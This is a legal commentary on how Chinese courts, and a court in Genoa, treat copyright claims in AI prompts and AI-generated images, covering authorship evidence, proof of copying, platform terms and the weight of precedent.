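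A commission brief is closer to what the company wrote. Mondaq's *Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works*, on American law, gives the example of a person who commissions a sculpture and makes suggestions. That person is not the sculptor, although someone who sketches the design may be an author. A client who used the company's 26 words to order a turquoise butterfly from a painter would have chosen the subject and style and left the drawing to the painter. But the example concerns who made the sculpture, and copyright could still cover the client's instructions if they came in a beautifully written letter.

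The company preferred to compare its prompts with a screenplay. It argued that a prompt gives Midjourney "semantic guidance" and "style clues" in the same way that a script guides the director and actors on story, shots and atmosphere. This is a good answer to the defendants' claim that a prompt is only one stage of creation, because an early stage in making one work can be a complete work of another kind. Chiung Yao finished the *Meihualao* script in October 1992 and never published it on paper. The public knew the story from the television series and the novel, but the Beijing courts still protected the script.

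But a screenplay contains far more than these prompts do. It sets the order of the scenes and what the characters say, and much of this reaches the audience in the finished film. People looking at the butterfly picture never see the phrase "Complex and delicate butterfly texture". The stage design comparison has a similar problem, because a design plan normally fixes where things stand and what they look like, and the company left most of that to Midjourney.

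The company also compared prompts to outlines of literary works, which was probably more accurate but less helpful to its case. Asia IP's *Protecting your ideas under China's copyright law* warns that synopses and treatments, the short summaries from which writers develop a script, might not qualify for copyright however creative they are, and "Mucha butterfly on papyrus with biological notes" is shorter than most synopses.

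### Too few ways of saying it

When an idea can be put into words in only one or a few ways, copyright in those words would also give the owner the idea, so courts refuse to protect them. Chinese lawyers call this limited expression. The Supreme People's Court applied the rule in a dispute between works on the same historical theme, and later made the decision a guiding case, which lower courts should refer to in similar disputes. In an account of the case, *Zhang X v. Lei X and Zhao X (Disputes over Copyright Infringement)*, one of the judges writes that copyright does not protect necessary scenes or limited means of expression (Li, 2020).

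The company denied that its prompts were limited in this way, saying that no format or technical standard dictated the words and that natural language had left it plenty of freedom. Wu argues similarly that prompts in general have no fixed template and that different prompts can produce similar outputs. The judges do not seem to have answered this argument directly, though they came close when they called the phrases conventional.

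The company was right that the turquoise prompt could be written in many ways, but they all make the same request. Its eight phrases can go in 40,320 different orders, and a writer could also replace "Hand drawn manuscript" with "manuscript drawn by hand". A rival could avoid a copyright limited to the company's exact version by swapping two phrases, but a copyright covering every version would give the company control of the request itself.

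Some of the terms also have no good substitute. A user who wants Mucha's style can write "a Czech poster artist of the 1890s", but that will give the model less information. The company's argument that short phrases suit the model best weakens its case on this point.

A prompt made of common elements could still qualify. In Chiung Yao's case, the Beijing High People's Court accepted that plots which are unprotected individually can form an original whole when an author combines them. But the combination itself has to contribute something, as the sequence of events does in a plot. The argument from limited expression is convincing for a list of requirements that could go in any order, and it explains the Huangpu result better than the test of lines and colours does.

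### The two policy reasons

The judges added that protecting prompts would be bad for the public because it would restrict the free use of language and hold back AI. They reasoned that varied prompts help to develop AI's uses, and that broad rights would drastically reduce "the instructions and data available to AI". Judge Hu Guyue repeated both reasons to 环球网 and said that protecting such simple keyword combinations would defeat the law's purpose of encouraging creation.

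The concern about language is a good reason to refuse protection to short strings of stock terms. Even if protection covered only exact copying, ordinary users would have to know that a prompt was protected before they could change a word to avoid copying it, and defending against even a weak claim costs money. The concern is much weaker for a paragraph of original prose, which other people are very unlikely to need word for word.

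For longer prompts, a narrow right would address most of the concern. Kim Hyun-kyung, a Korean law professor, proposes a similar approach for AI outputs in *생성형AI 창작과 '아이디어·표현 이분법'의 한계 검토*. A court would filter out common styles and whatever the machine contributed, then give only "thin protection" to the remaining human expression and require strict proof of copying. The same approach could work for prompts. Filtering would leave almost nothing of the six prompts in this case, but the line about pear trees would remain nearly intact if a user had newly written it.

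The argument about AI innovation is weaker. Copyright in one prompt leaves every other wording available, so protection seems unlikely to shrink the supply of instructions drastically, and the published extracts contain no evidence that it would. Refusing protection could even reduce the supply available to other developers, because 정 advises companies to keep valuable prompts secret on the grounds that copyright is unlikely to cover them. Wu expects protection to encourage people to write and sell prompts, but warns that too much would create monopolies.

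万 and 李 argue that copyright law should not change its rules to serve outside aims, and that it only needs to let the AI industry operate normally, not give it an extra incentive. They are writing about AI-generated content, but if they are right, the needs of the AI industry are no reason to deny copyright to a text that otherwise qualifies. The judges may not have meant to deny it to such texts. Their warning was about "short instructions, keyword combinations, and similar types of prompts" and about excessive rights, which leaves room for a narrow right in a prompt that somebody has really written.

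## Proving authorship, copying and infringement

The company would have lost even if copyright had covered its prompts. According to China IP Law Update, the judges' third ground for ruling against it was that it had not proved that the defendants controlled UNI2T, the Midjourney account that had used the same six prompts. Some accounts of the case omit this finding, and 정 states as fact the company's unproven allegation that the defendants entered the same prompts on the same platform.

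Whoever ran the UNI2T account almost certainly did not come up with the prompts independently. The six prompts total 183 words in Sookman's version, and two people would not choose the same 183 words by chance. But the match does not identify the person behind the account. Midjourney showed users' pictures and prompts to the public, so Zhu and Sheng could have taken their pictures from UNI2T's page without typing or even reading a prompt. In that case they would have published a stranger's pictures without copying the company's text.

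### The links between two accounts

A claimant in this position has to prove that it owns its account, that it wrote the prompt, that it did so first, that the defendant had access to the prompt, and that the defendant controlled the account used to copy it. Chinese civil courts generally accept a fact once the evidence makes it highly likely.

The defendants disputed the company's ownership of BYShanC. Only UNI2T appears in the reported third ground, so the judges may have accepted that the company owned BYShanC, or may not have needed to decide. Ownership of an account is usually easy to prove. In *Li v. Liu*, the Beijing Internet Court had both parties watch while the plaintiff logged in to the relevant Xiaohongshu account with a code sent to a mobile phone.

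Under Chinese law, employees often keep the copyright in what they write at work, and the employer gets only a priority right to use it, unless a contract says otherwise or the text counts as the company's own work. A company that wants to sue over prompts should therefore have the rights assigned to it in writing.

Authorship is harder to prove than ownership of the account. Midjourney's history can show that BYShanC entered a prompt on a certain day, but not whether the user wrote it, found it in somebody else's gallery or got it from a chatbot. Earlier drafts of the prompt are the best evidence of who wrote it.

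The claimant also has to show that it wrote the prompts first, because identical texts do not show who copied whom. The company entered its prompts in August 2022, but the reports of the case give no date for UNI2T's. Since both accounts were on Midjourney, the platform's timestamps should show whose prompts came first.

Chinese courts commonly infer copying when the defendant had access to the earlier work and the two texts are substantially similar. Access was the easiest element to prove in this case because anyone could read the company's prompts on Midjourney. That public display would also have defeated any claim that the prompts were secret. A shared mistake is especially good evidence of copying. If the company really did type "biolysical" in its fifth prompt, and UNI2T typed it too, UNI2T's owner could hardly deny copying.

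The company failed to prove who controlled the second account. Midjourney is an American company, so a Chinese court cannot easily make it name an account holder. A claimant can look for the same username or profile picture on a defendant's other accounts. It can also ask the court to order the defendant to open its own Midjourney account and show where its pictures came from. Under Chinese evidence rules, if a party refuses without good reason to produce evidence it controls, the court may accept the other side's version of what that evidence contains. It is unclear from the reports whether the company asked for such an order.

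Finding one of the defendants' pictures in UNI2T's history would have been weak evidence that the account was theirs, because anyone could have downloaded the picture from there. The company would have needed something that only the account holder was likely to have, such as a picture that the defendants posted before it appeared on Midjourney's public pages.

### Midjourney's terms

The defendants also argued that Midjourney's terms of service put every prompt into an open, remixable public domain. The judges don't appear to have ruled on this argument. China IP Law Update doesn't list it among the holdings, and the terms had nothing to license because the prompts weren't protected works.

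The argument was partly right. Under Midjourney's terms in 2022, the service was an open community where other people could use and remix publicly posted images and prompts. Users gave Midjourney a permanent, worldwide licence to copy, adapt and display their prompts, and Midjourney could pass that permission on to others. Users who wanted to avoid public display had to pay extra. Later versions of the terms, at least up to 2025, kept this arrangement, with a "stealth" mode on the more expensive plans.

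Calling it "public domain" is inaccurate, though, because a work in the public domain has no copyright owner, whereas a user can license only rights the user still has. In a 2025 case about a picture of half a heart, the Changshu People's Court read Midjourney's agreement as leaving the rights in outputs with users, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025).

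The terms would probably protect some uses and not others. Entering a public prompt into Midjourney again, with or without changes, is close to the ordinary meaning of remixing, and it is what UNI2T did. A company might therefore have lost on this point even if its prompt were protected and it had fully proved copying. The terms give much weaker support to someone who prints the prompt in a manual, sells it in a collection or enters it into a rival image generator, so 정 is right to warn that a published prompt is not automatically free to use.

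A court would also want the version of the terms that applied when the company entered its prompts, and perhaps the version that UNI2T's owner had accepted. Midjourney revises its terms, so a claimant or defendant who relies on them should save a dated copy.

### Personal learning

Finally, the defendants argued that any use was fair because it was for personal learning. The reported holdings don't include a ruling on this argument. Article 24 of the Copyright Law lets people use a published work for their own study, research or enjoyment without permission or payment. They must credit the author and must not interfere with the work's normal use or unreasonably harm the owner's interests.

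Someone who enters a stranger's prompt at home to see how it works has a decent case under this exception. Zhu and Sheng's case looks weaker because of the Xiaohongshu posts and the art book. But the work in dispute was the text of the prompts, so if they typed the prompts privately and published only pictures, they could argue that they used the text privately. The company's best answer would be that copying six prompts to make a book is not purely for learning.

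The defence is also hard to reconcile with the defendants' argument that entering a prompt is not an act of publication, because the exception covers only published works. A defendant may argue in the alternative, but these two defendants should have chosen one argument. The public display on Midjourney makes publication the more natural reading.

### The cat pendant case

In another case, the evidence failed at an earlier step, proving that the claimant had created the work. A content creator named Zhou sued a Beijing technology company over an AI-generated picture called "Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant". Zhou had posted it in a WeChat group chat while the two were business partners, then found the company using it for promotion in October 2023 and again in March 2024. Zhou claimed infringement of the rights of attribution and online dissemination, and sought damages and a public apology. The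 company replied that both sides had worked on the materials and the prompts, and that Zhou could not prove how the picture was made.

Zhou had no records from the time. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, Zhou tried to recreate the process with the same software during the lawsuit. The judges found that this relied on a function that generates descriptive words from a picture, so it did not reproduce the original prompts. Anyone with the picture, including the defendant, could have done the same. Zhou lost, and the appeal court upheld the decision, which the Beijing Internet Court announced in September 2025.

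A rerun can still be useful for testing the original prompt and settings when the claimant has kept them, as in *Li v. Liu*, but Zhou had no such records.

The court wanted Zhou to explain the thinking behind the picture, the commands entered, and how the results were selected and modified, with evidence for each. Wang Yanjie, a judge of the court, said suitable evidence includes prompts, successive versions, sketches, and records of selection and modification. She said the burden of proof is essentially the same as for traditional works, but that judges need to look more closely at each case because generating a picture takes much less intellectual effort than painting one.

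Zhou claimed copyright in a picture, so the decision applies to prompts only by analogy. A court has less reason to ask what AI contributed to a prompt than to a picture. Drafts would still help prove who wrote a prompt, because a court may well suspect that a chatbot wrote a long one.

*China Trends and Developments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the Zhou and Huangpu decisions as part of one shift towards strict demands for creation records. This describes Zhou's case well but the Huangpu case less well. The company in the Huangpu case could produce its prompts, and a fuller record of how it wrote them would not have made the phrases less conventional or connected the defendants to UNI2T.

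张 (2025), in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*, an article on copyright in AI outputs, would go further and require authors to produce the creation record as part of their proof. That would discourage invented accounts of how a work was made, but it would be harsh on a user whose platform had deleted the originals, and harsher still if courts extended it to a prompt that its author had plainly written. Keeping such records is still good practice. After the maker of a 47-episode AI drama won a case in Wuhan, the judge similarly advised creators to keep scripts, draft prompts, generation records, project files and proof of first publication, according to Legal Daily's *改名"搬运"AI微短剧是否构成侵权？* (2026).

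Someone who may want to claim copyright in a prompt should keep:

- the exact prompt and settings, with the platform's own timestamp and the account name;
- dated drafts, including any chatbot conversation that contributed wording;
- proof of who controls the account and, for a company, the written assignment from the employee;
- the outputs, with a note of which ones the user chose or edited, in case the picture also comes into dispute;
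- proof of when and where the prompt first became public;
- the terms of service in force on that day.

Records held by the platform are better evidence than screenshots, which are easy to fake. The Supreme People's Court's Opinions on disputes involving AI (*关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, 2026) address the use of AI to supply false material to courts. Having a notary record the other side's online account before sending a complaint is also worthwhile, because the owner may delete it.

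### What a win would have covered

Suppose that the company had proved everything and that copyright covered the lapis lazuli prompt, the shorter of the two about butterflies. A rival could do several things with it:

| What the rival does | Does the text get copied? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Types the whole prompt into an image generator | Yes | Infringes, unless the terms or personal study excuse it |
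| Prints the prompt in a book or sells it in a collection | Yes | Infringes |
| Replaces "lapis lazuli" with "topaz" and runs it | Nearly all of it | Depends on how narrow the protection is |
| Publishes only the resulting picture | No | Probably does not infringe |
| Asks for the same picture in new words | No | Does not infringe |

Typing a prompt into Midjourney makes a lasting digital copy, because the service stores the prompt with the picture. By default it also shows the prompt to other users, so a rival who enters someone else's prompt may be putting it online as well as reproducing it.

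The generated picture need not contain any of the prompt's words. It shows a blue butterfly, old paper and Mucha's curving lines, all of which anyone may use. Posting it on Xiaohongshu or printing it in an art book would therefore be hard to describe as copying or distributing the prompt.

A picture or film can infringe copyright in a text if it takes enough of the text's expression. Beijing Daily's *AI漫剧一键生成，随意使用他人文字作品算不算侵权？* (2026) describes a recent Tianjin case in which the defendant fed someone else's text into an AI tool and published the resulting comic drama. The judge compared the drama with the text sentence by sentence, found them substantially similar and treated the drama as an adaptation. The judge relied on Article 12 of the Supreme People's Court's Opinions, which makes AI users liable if they knew or should have known of an earlier work, generated something substantially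 similar and have no reasonable defence.

The Tianjin dispute is weak authority because it ended in a mediated settlement. It also concerned a comic drama, which can carry over a story and its dialogue in a way that a single picture of a butterfly cannot. A claimant whose prompt told a story in detail would have more to look for in the output. In any case, the company had not claimed the adaptation right.

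Rewording is the simplest way around the copyright. A rival could ask for "a deep blue butterfly by Mucha, its two halves identical, drawn on old Egyptian reed paper with a naturalist's jottings". This uses the company's idea but few of its words, and Midjourney would probably return a similar picture. Sookman notes that the judgment did not deal with similar images made from independently written prompts. Under ordinary copyright rules, a person who writes a new prompt has fairly clearly not copied the old one, even if both produce the same kind of butterfly.

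A rival may not need to see the prompt to make a similar picture. It could upload the company's published butterfly picture to the descriptive function, which Zhou relied on unsuccessfully as evidence, and run the words that the software suggests. If that infringes any right, it is a right in the picture, which the company did not claim.

A win could therefore have brought some compensation and an order to stop copying the six texts. It would probably not have removed the pictures from Xiaohongshu or the art book from sale.

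## Claiming the generated image instead of the prompt

If the company had claimed copyright in its pictures, it would not have had to compare its text with the pictures in the defendants' posts and art book. It would also have depended less on the UNI2T account, because the defendants had published the pictures, whoever typed the prompts.

A claim to copyright in the pictures was plausible, because a Beijing court had protected an AI-generated picture two years before the Huangpu judgment. The company may have chosen to claim its prompts because they were copied word for word, while the pictures were only nearly identical. It may also have kept too few records of how it made the pictures. Both explanations are guesses, but they fit the decided cases, in which records and exact copying matter a great deal.

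### The portrait in Li v. Liu

In February 2023 the plaintiff, Li, used Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic portrait of a young woman at dusk, and posted it on Xiaohongshu labelled "AI illustration". A few days later Liu, who published poems on the platform Baijiahao, used the portrait to illustrate one about love and peach blossom. The watermark with Li's user number was missing. Li asked for an apology and 5,000 yuan.

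The Beijing Internet Court recorded how Li made the portrait, down to the settings:

1. Li downloaded a model for realistic Asian faces and a small add-on model for women in traditional Chinese dress. Li then entered 25 English phrases, such as "film grain" and "golden hour", and a much longer negative prompt, which lists what the picture should not contain. Li set the strength of the prompt (*w* in the formula for removing noise) to 9 and fixed the seed at 2692150200.
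2. Li changed the weight of the add-on model to 0.75.
3. Li lowered the seed by one.
4. Li added nine phrases to the prompt, including "cool pose" and "masterpiece".

Each step produced one picture, and Liu used the fourth.

The judges accepted that Stable Diffusion had drawn nearly all the lines and colours. They still found Li's personal expression in the portrait, because Li had designed the figure through the prompts and the layout through the settings, and had then kept adjusting both. They excluded only "mechanical" results, which are the same for everyone who follows the same formula.

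This was generous to Li. Nobody can predict what a new seed will do to a picture. Li wrote only the opening of the negative prompt and copied the rest from a forum. Of the settings in the judgment, only the picture's height was a deliberate choice about layout. Li's remaining contributions were the choice of models, 34 mostly stock phrases, and the decision to stop at the fourth picture.

The judges also addressed the comparison to a commissioned painting, where a client who describes the painting to a painter does not become its author. They answered that a model, unlike a painter who has a will and adds their own choices, has no free will and is not a legal person. They also ruled out the model's designers, who had only made a tool and had no part in this picture, so Li was the only remaining candidate for author.

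The argument has a gap because, once the judges had ruled out the model and its designers, the author could have been Li, or the portrait could have had no author and been free for anyone to use. The comparison therefore helps Li only if Li's choices show in the portrait, and the judgment had little evidence of that.

Li won an apology and 500 yuan (about US$70), the lowest sum the Copyright Law allows when a court sets the damages itself. Liu had pointed out that one online seller offered more than 12,000 AI pictures of beautiful women for 9.9 yuan. The judges did not accept such offers as a measure of the portrait's value, but they clearly considered that value low.

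### Half a heart and three chairs

The second picture to win protection involved more work after generation. Its maker, Lin, used Midjourney to create half a heart floating on water in front of a city, with its reflection forming the other half, and then refined the picture in Photoshop. A company that makes inflatable models and a property company posted very similar pictures. They also built a real half-heart at one of the property company's sites.

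The Changshu People's Court relied on how Lin had written the prompt and modified the picture afterwards, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper. The court found that these choices made the picture a work of fine art, and that the defendants had infringed the rights of attribution and online dissemination. They had to pay 10,000 yuan in total, and the inflatables company had to apologise on Xiaohongshu for three days. Neither side appealed.

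Lin lost on the installation because the judges limited the copyright to the flat picture in Lin's registration certificate. They held that the defendants could build half a heart on water, an idea that many earlier works had used. The certificate is little evidence of originality, because China registers pictures without examining whether they deserve protection.

Less than two weeks after the Changshu court announced that result, the court in Zhangjiagang rejected a claim to three Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs in pink, blue and orange. The plaintiff had posted the pictures and her prompt on Xiaohongshu to attract manufacturers. The prompt was "Children's chair with jelly texture, shape of cute pink butterfly, glass texture, light background". A business approached her about a licence, but the talks failed. The defendants then used her prompt to generate similar designs,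 modified them over several rounds, and sold the chairs.

The plaintiff claimed 200,000 yuan but received nothing, and her appeal to the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court failed. The trial court accepted that a picture made with AI can be a work, but required a record of the process that showed the user's own choices and modifications. She had no such record. When she entered almost the same prompts again, the new pictures differed significantly from the originals, which the judges took as a sign that she had not determined the design.

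The failed reruns are weaker evidence than the judges thought, because being able to repeat a result is little evidence of who made the creative choices. A watercolour painter is still the author of a wash they can't repeat exactly. Li could replay the process on video because Li still had the original seed and model, but someone who typed only "chair" and saved the seed could do the same without having designed anything.

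The missing record of revisions was a better reason to reject the claim. Technology's Legal Edge concludes from the portrait, half-heart and chairs cases that a user who revises an image over several rounds has a good chance of protection, while a first output is highly unlikely to qualify. The rule of thumb is sensible, but the blog goes too far in saying that both successful plaintiffs edited their pictures after generation. Lin did, but the Beijing judgment records no later editing by Li.

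The chair designer might have lost even if she had held copyright in her pictures. The defendants had made chairs, and they could have used the reasoning in the half-heart case to argue that they took only the idea of a jelly-like butterfly chair.

### A drama in 47 episodes

The strongest claim so far came from a professional studio. Early in 2026 it finished a drama of 47 very short episodes, totaling about an hour, with pictures and voices generated mainly by AI. Within a day of its release, another company had renamed the series and posted all of it on its own account with advertisements inserted.

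Legal Daily reported in October 2026 that the Jiang'an District People's Court in Wuhan had ruled for the studio. The judges reviewed each stage of production and found that people had planned and written the script, turned the storyboard into prompts, and chosen the characters and settings. People had also discarded clips that did not match the plan, edited the rest, corrected details and added subtitles. The judges concluded that the studio could foresee the finished expression and had real control over it, and that AI was only a tool.

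The court classified the series as an audiovisual work and awarded the studio 20,000 yuan, including expenses. That comes to about 425 yuan an episode, less than Li received for one portrait. Neither side appealed.

| Case | Prompts | Revisions | Later editing | Records | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait, Beijing, 2023 | 25 phrases, plus a negative prompt mostly copied from a forum | Model weight, seed, nine added phrases | None recorded | Original file, prompts, settings, seed, video of the process | Copyright; 500 yuan and an apology |
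| Half-heart, Changshu, 2025 | Written and reworked in Midjourney | Changes to the prompt and the picture | Photoshop | Copyright registration | Copyright in the flat picture only; 10,000 yuan and an apology |
| Butterfly chairs, Zhangjiagang, 2025 | One short description | None proved | None proved | Published prompt, no record of the process, failed reruns | No copyright |
| 47-episode drama, Wuhan, 2026 | Prompts based on a storyboard | Prompts adjusted, unsuitable clips rejected | Cutting, corrections, subtitles | Evidence of each stage from script to final cut | Copyright; 20,000 yuan |

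The cases also differ in what the defendants took. In Beijing and Wuhan they used the plaintiff's finished files, so the judges never had to decide which parts of the picture or film belonged to the human author. In Zhangjiagang the defendants generated their own pictures from the plaintiff's prompt. The Shanghai dispute seems closer to Zhangjiagang in this respect, which would have made it harder for the plaintiff to claim copyright in the pictures.

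### Prompts in Beijing and prompts in Shanghai

Li's prompt and the Shanghai company's prompts are the same kind of text. Li divided the portrait prompt into type of art, subject, setting, composition and style, which is close to the five-part structure that the Huangpu judges found in the company's prompts. The Beijing court treated Li's phrases as part of what made the picture a work, whereas the Huangpu judges considered the company's phrases only ideas.

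Both results can be right because one plaintiff claimed a picture and the other claimed a text. Zhang Jinping (张), a law professor in Beijing, points out that a prompt with original wording can be a literary work, but that even a detailed prompt is only an idea in relation to the picture, because the prompt consists of words and the picture of visual elements. The rewritten butterfly prompt, with its naturalist and torn wing, could therefore be protected as a text and still be only an idea for a painting.

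Ordinary words can also contribute to an original picture. 张 gives the example of a photographer who asks a sitter for a playful look. The request is not an oral work, but it is part of how the photographer arranged the portrait. Similarly, the phrase "golden hour" may have no literary value and still be one of the choices that shaped Li's portrait.

The Beijing judges also considered Li's choice of models, settings and final picture. The Huangpu judges were deciding only a claim to the text of the prompts, so the number of pictures the company had made or rejected did not matter.

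The courts' reasons are harder to reconcile than their results. The Beijing judges counted the order in which Li arranged the phrases as part of the intellectual input, while the Huangpu judges found no meaningful arrangement in a very similar list. It is also hard to see why choosing film grain, soft focus and "best quality" shows individuality if choosing Mucha, papyrus and mirror symmetry does not. The Beijing judges could reply that they found the individuality in the finished portrait, after Li's adjustments, though these were slight.

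A defendant in an image case could also combine the two judgments to argue that the user supplied an idea, the machine supplied the expression, and so nobody owns the result. The Huangpu judges wrote that only specific lines and colours count as the expression of a picture, and the Beijing judges accepted that the model had drawn them.

The Beijing judges treated the model as a tool, so an image it generates counts as the user's expression, much as a photograph is the photographer's. The Huangpu judges did not have to decide whether they agreed, and the Supreme People's Court has not settled the question.

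### How much control a user needs

Chinese scholars disagree about the same point. In 张's survey of the debate, supporters of protection say the user's originality lies in designing and revising the prompts. Opponents reply that prompts are ideas and that users can neither foresee nor control what the AI generates from them. Others are undecided because they fear that protection will blur the line between idea and expression, but also that copyright will become marginal if it ignores AI.

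Zhang used to be sceptical of users' claims to copyright in generated images but came to accept them as decided cases showed what users contribute. The argument starts from photography. In 1884 the US Supreme Court held that Napoleon Sarony was the author of his photograph of Oscar Wilde because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light. All of this was visible before he took the photograph, and the camera recorded it without changing it.

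张 thinks the Beijing judges' comparison with a camera needs extra conditions, because a prompt is not a visible arrangement and a generator does not simply record it. The user must describe the key elements of the picture but need not describe every detail, just as a photographer need not give instructions about a sitter's fingernails. The user must also make reasonable efforts to control the generator until those elements appear in the output, which 张 calls controlled fixation. Finally, the user must prove all this with a record of the process.

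Zhang's example of controlled fixation is another Wuhan case, about a single picture. The judges found that the plaintiff's prompts corresponded to the picture's elements and effects, called this "mapping", and protected the picture. But mapping is easy to achieve, because a working generator will produce a turquoise butterfly for anyone who types "turquoise butterfly". The test is useful only if the matching elements are also original, and in the Shanghai case they were a familiar painter, material and layout.

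张 would refuse protection to the first output of even a detailed prompt, because nobody can tell whether its merits come from the user or the machine. This test could penalise skilled users. Lin, who made the half-heart, used to need 80 to 100 rounds to get a satisfactory picture, but with practice needed 30 to 50, and sometimes little more than ten. A user who became good enough to succeed at the first attempt would fail the test despite having more control than a beginner. Courts would do better to treat revisions as evidence of control than as a condition of protection.

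The requirement for records is also controversial. Another Chinese scholar, Jiang Ge, argues that owners have no duty to keep them, because the cost would make licensing and lawsuits less practical. Zhang argues that the requirement doesn't conflict with the treaty rule that copyright arises without formalities, because the right still arises automatically and the record only proves it. That is fair in principle, but a right that its owner can't prove has little practical value, as Zhou found in the cat pendant case. Zhang accepts that enforcement will cost more than for traditional works and suggests that AI companies build recording tools into their services.

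The record would also make it harder for users to claim copyright in an output and then blame the AI provider when the output copies someone else's work. 张 worried about this because a Guangzhou court had held a provider directly liable for pictures of the character Ultraman. The Supreme People's Court's Opinions of 2026, which make users liable in some cases, have since reduced the problem.

万 and 李 give users less credit for prompting, because they doubt that elaborate instructions are enough to make an output original. On their view, the half-heart and the Wuhan drama look safer than Li's portrait, because Lin and the studio also worked on what the AI had produced, while Li only gave instructions and chose a result.

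王 (Wang Qian, a professor in Shanghai) belongs to 张's group of opponents. But his view of *Paper Kite* shows that he accepts copyright protection for a film that people assemble from AI clips, though not for the individual clips. He distinguishes output that AI generates on its own after a prompt from output that people select, arrange and guide. He compares the assembled film to a journal whose editors choose ten articles from more than 300 submissions.

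The comparison fits the Wuhan drama, except that an author normally has copyright in each article, while 王 considers a single AI clip unoriginal. The Wuhan judges called the drama an audiovisual work, which might give the studio more protection for individual scenes than a compilation would. They did not have to decide whether it does, because the defendant had taken all 47 episodes. A studio can also rely on its script to protect single clips, since a clip that repeats enough of the dialogue may infringe the script's copyright.

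### What the Shanghai company would have had to prove

To claim the jellyfish, butterfly and other pictures, the company would have needed evidence from August 2022 of what happened after it entered each prompt. The published accounts mention no such evidence. Without it, the company would have been in much the same position as the designer of the butterfly chairs, with only a short prompt and a picture to support its claim.

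The way the company wrote its prompts might also have counted against it. 张 would deny even minimal creativity to a user who fills in a prompt template and takes the first result. A defendant would have cited the two nearly identical butterfly prompts. The company could have answered with evidence that it had rejected many butterfly images before it found the right one.

Even if the plaintiff had proved several rounds of careful work, and a court had followed the Beijing court and found copyright in its images, it would still have had to show that the defendants copied protected expression. That would have been harder if the defendants had generated new pictures from the same prompts, as seems likely.

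Two AI pictures of this kind are hard to compare. 张 would first ask whether ordinary viewers think one picture comes from the other, and then have people who work with prompts compare the two prompts for original choices. The Zhangjiagang court similarly compared prompts as well as pictures. The Shanghai company would have had strong evidence of copying, because the prompts were identical, but it would then have had to identify the original choices in them, and the Huangpu judges found none.

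The company might instead have pointed to details in the pictures, such as the veins in the wings or the ornament in the margins. These are specific enough to be expression, but Midjourney supplied them. 张 would limit a user's copyright to what the user determined and exclude the parts that the user neither planned nor foresaw. The company determined only the style, the subject and the symmetry, which are too general for copyright to protect.

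The company could best have solved this problem by editing the image. If someone there had redrawn the wings or painted the margins by hand, those details would have been both specific and made by a human. But a rival who generated a new picture from the same prompt would probably not reproduce them, so the edits would mostly have protected the company against people who copied the file.

### The Genoa order

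The Court of Genoa, in Italy, dealt with a similar problem of proof on 6 November 2026, exactly a year after the Huangpu judgment. It refused to stop sales of products based on "Italian Brainrot", a group of AI-generated meme creatures with mock-Italian names. A French rights-management company and two creators, from Indonesia and Brazil, had sought an urgent injunction against trading cards, figures, sticker albums and a magazine.

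The main evidence was a reconstructed ChatGPT session behind the lead character, according to *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), which relays an account of the order by the trade site PPC Land. The session lasted about 14 minutes and contained six prompts, plus a seventh whose result the creator discarded. The judge described this as "only 15 minutes" and found that it did not indicate authorship. An unsigned list of characters and an unproven description of the creative process did not help the claimants, who had to pay about €8,059 towards the other side's legal fees.

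Under a 2025 amendment, Italian copyright law can protect works made with AI tools if they result from the author's own intellectual work. This is close to what the Beijing judges required of Li. The creator in Genoa had entered more prompts than Li, who wrote one and revised it once, so the number of prompts doesn't explain why Li won and the Brainrot creators lost.

The length of the session does not explain it well either. A photographer can make an original picture in a fraction of a second, and nothing in Li's four steps required more than fifteen minutes. A fifteen-minute session may suggest that the creator did not think very hard, but the content of the prompts would be much better evidence of how much thought went into the image.

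The records differed more clearly. Li also reconstructed the process afterwards, but with the original models, settings and seed, so the judges could check the result. A reconstructed chat is much harder to verify. Coraggio (2026) draws the practical lesson in *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l'AI* that creators must be able to prove their authorship.

The Genoa decision is also only interim. The judge had to decide whether the claimants had shown that they probably held a copyright, and a full trial could include more evidence about how they made the characters. They have kept an unfair competition claim for that trial. The same characters are the subject of an American dispute between the maker of a hit game and a French startup that represents several young creators, according to WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*.

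## How much the ruling counts in China and abroad

The judge in Genoa had no duty to consider the Huangpu judgment, and most Chinese judges have little more obligation to do so. A Chinese judgment binds only its parties, and other courts decide cases under the statutes and the Supreme People's Court's formal interpretations of them. The Huangpu court is also at the lowest of China's four court levels. Another Shanghai trial court could disagree with it in a later case about prompts, and the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court, which normally hears the appeals, could disagree with both.

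Earlier cases still matter in practice. Under rules that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2020, judges have to search for similar cases when a dispute lacks clear rules, which is true of a claim over a prompt. How much weight they give to a case depends partly on its status:

| Status | Who selects it | What a later court does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding case | Supreme People's Court | Should refer to it in a similar dispute, and must respond if a party relies on it |
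| Reference case in the national case database | Supreme People's Court, after review | Should search for it and consult it, and must respond if a party relies on it |
| Typical case | Supreme People's Court or a lower court | May consult it |
| Ordinary judgment | Nobody | May consult it, especially if it comes from a higher court |

Guiding cases and typical cases differ less in practice than the table suggests, because a trial judge who departs from a case that the local high court has chosen as an example runs some risk of reversal on appeal.

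### The selection in Shanghai

In March 2026 Aaron Wininger wrote on China IP Law Update that the Huangpu case might have limited value as a precedent "at this time" because it was neither a guiding case nor a typical case. But the Shanghai High People's Court soon named it one of its typical intellectual property cases.

City News Service had reported the selection by 3 May, so the court made it within eight weeks after Wininger's post. The most likely date is late April, because Chinese courts usually publish such lists around World Intellectual Property Day on 26 April. Kangxin's *Top Ten Intellectual Property Judicial Protection Cases of the Shanghai Courts* (2025) dates the previous year's announcement to 23 April.

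The Supreme People's Court released a separate national list of ten typical cases on 20 April 2026, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Typical Intellectual Property Cases of People's Courts* (2026). A place on that list would have carried more weight, but City News Service mentions only the Shanghai list.

The High People's Court said the case mattered because no earlier judgment had addressed whether prompts are works. It expected the decision to bring order to the market for AI creation, encourage "rational innovation" and reduce disputes caused by unclear boundaries. Cao Jie, a vice president of the court, called prompts the starting point of AI creation and said the AI industry needs to know how far prompts are protected.

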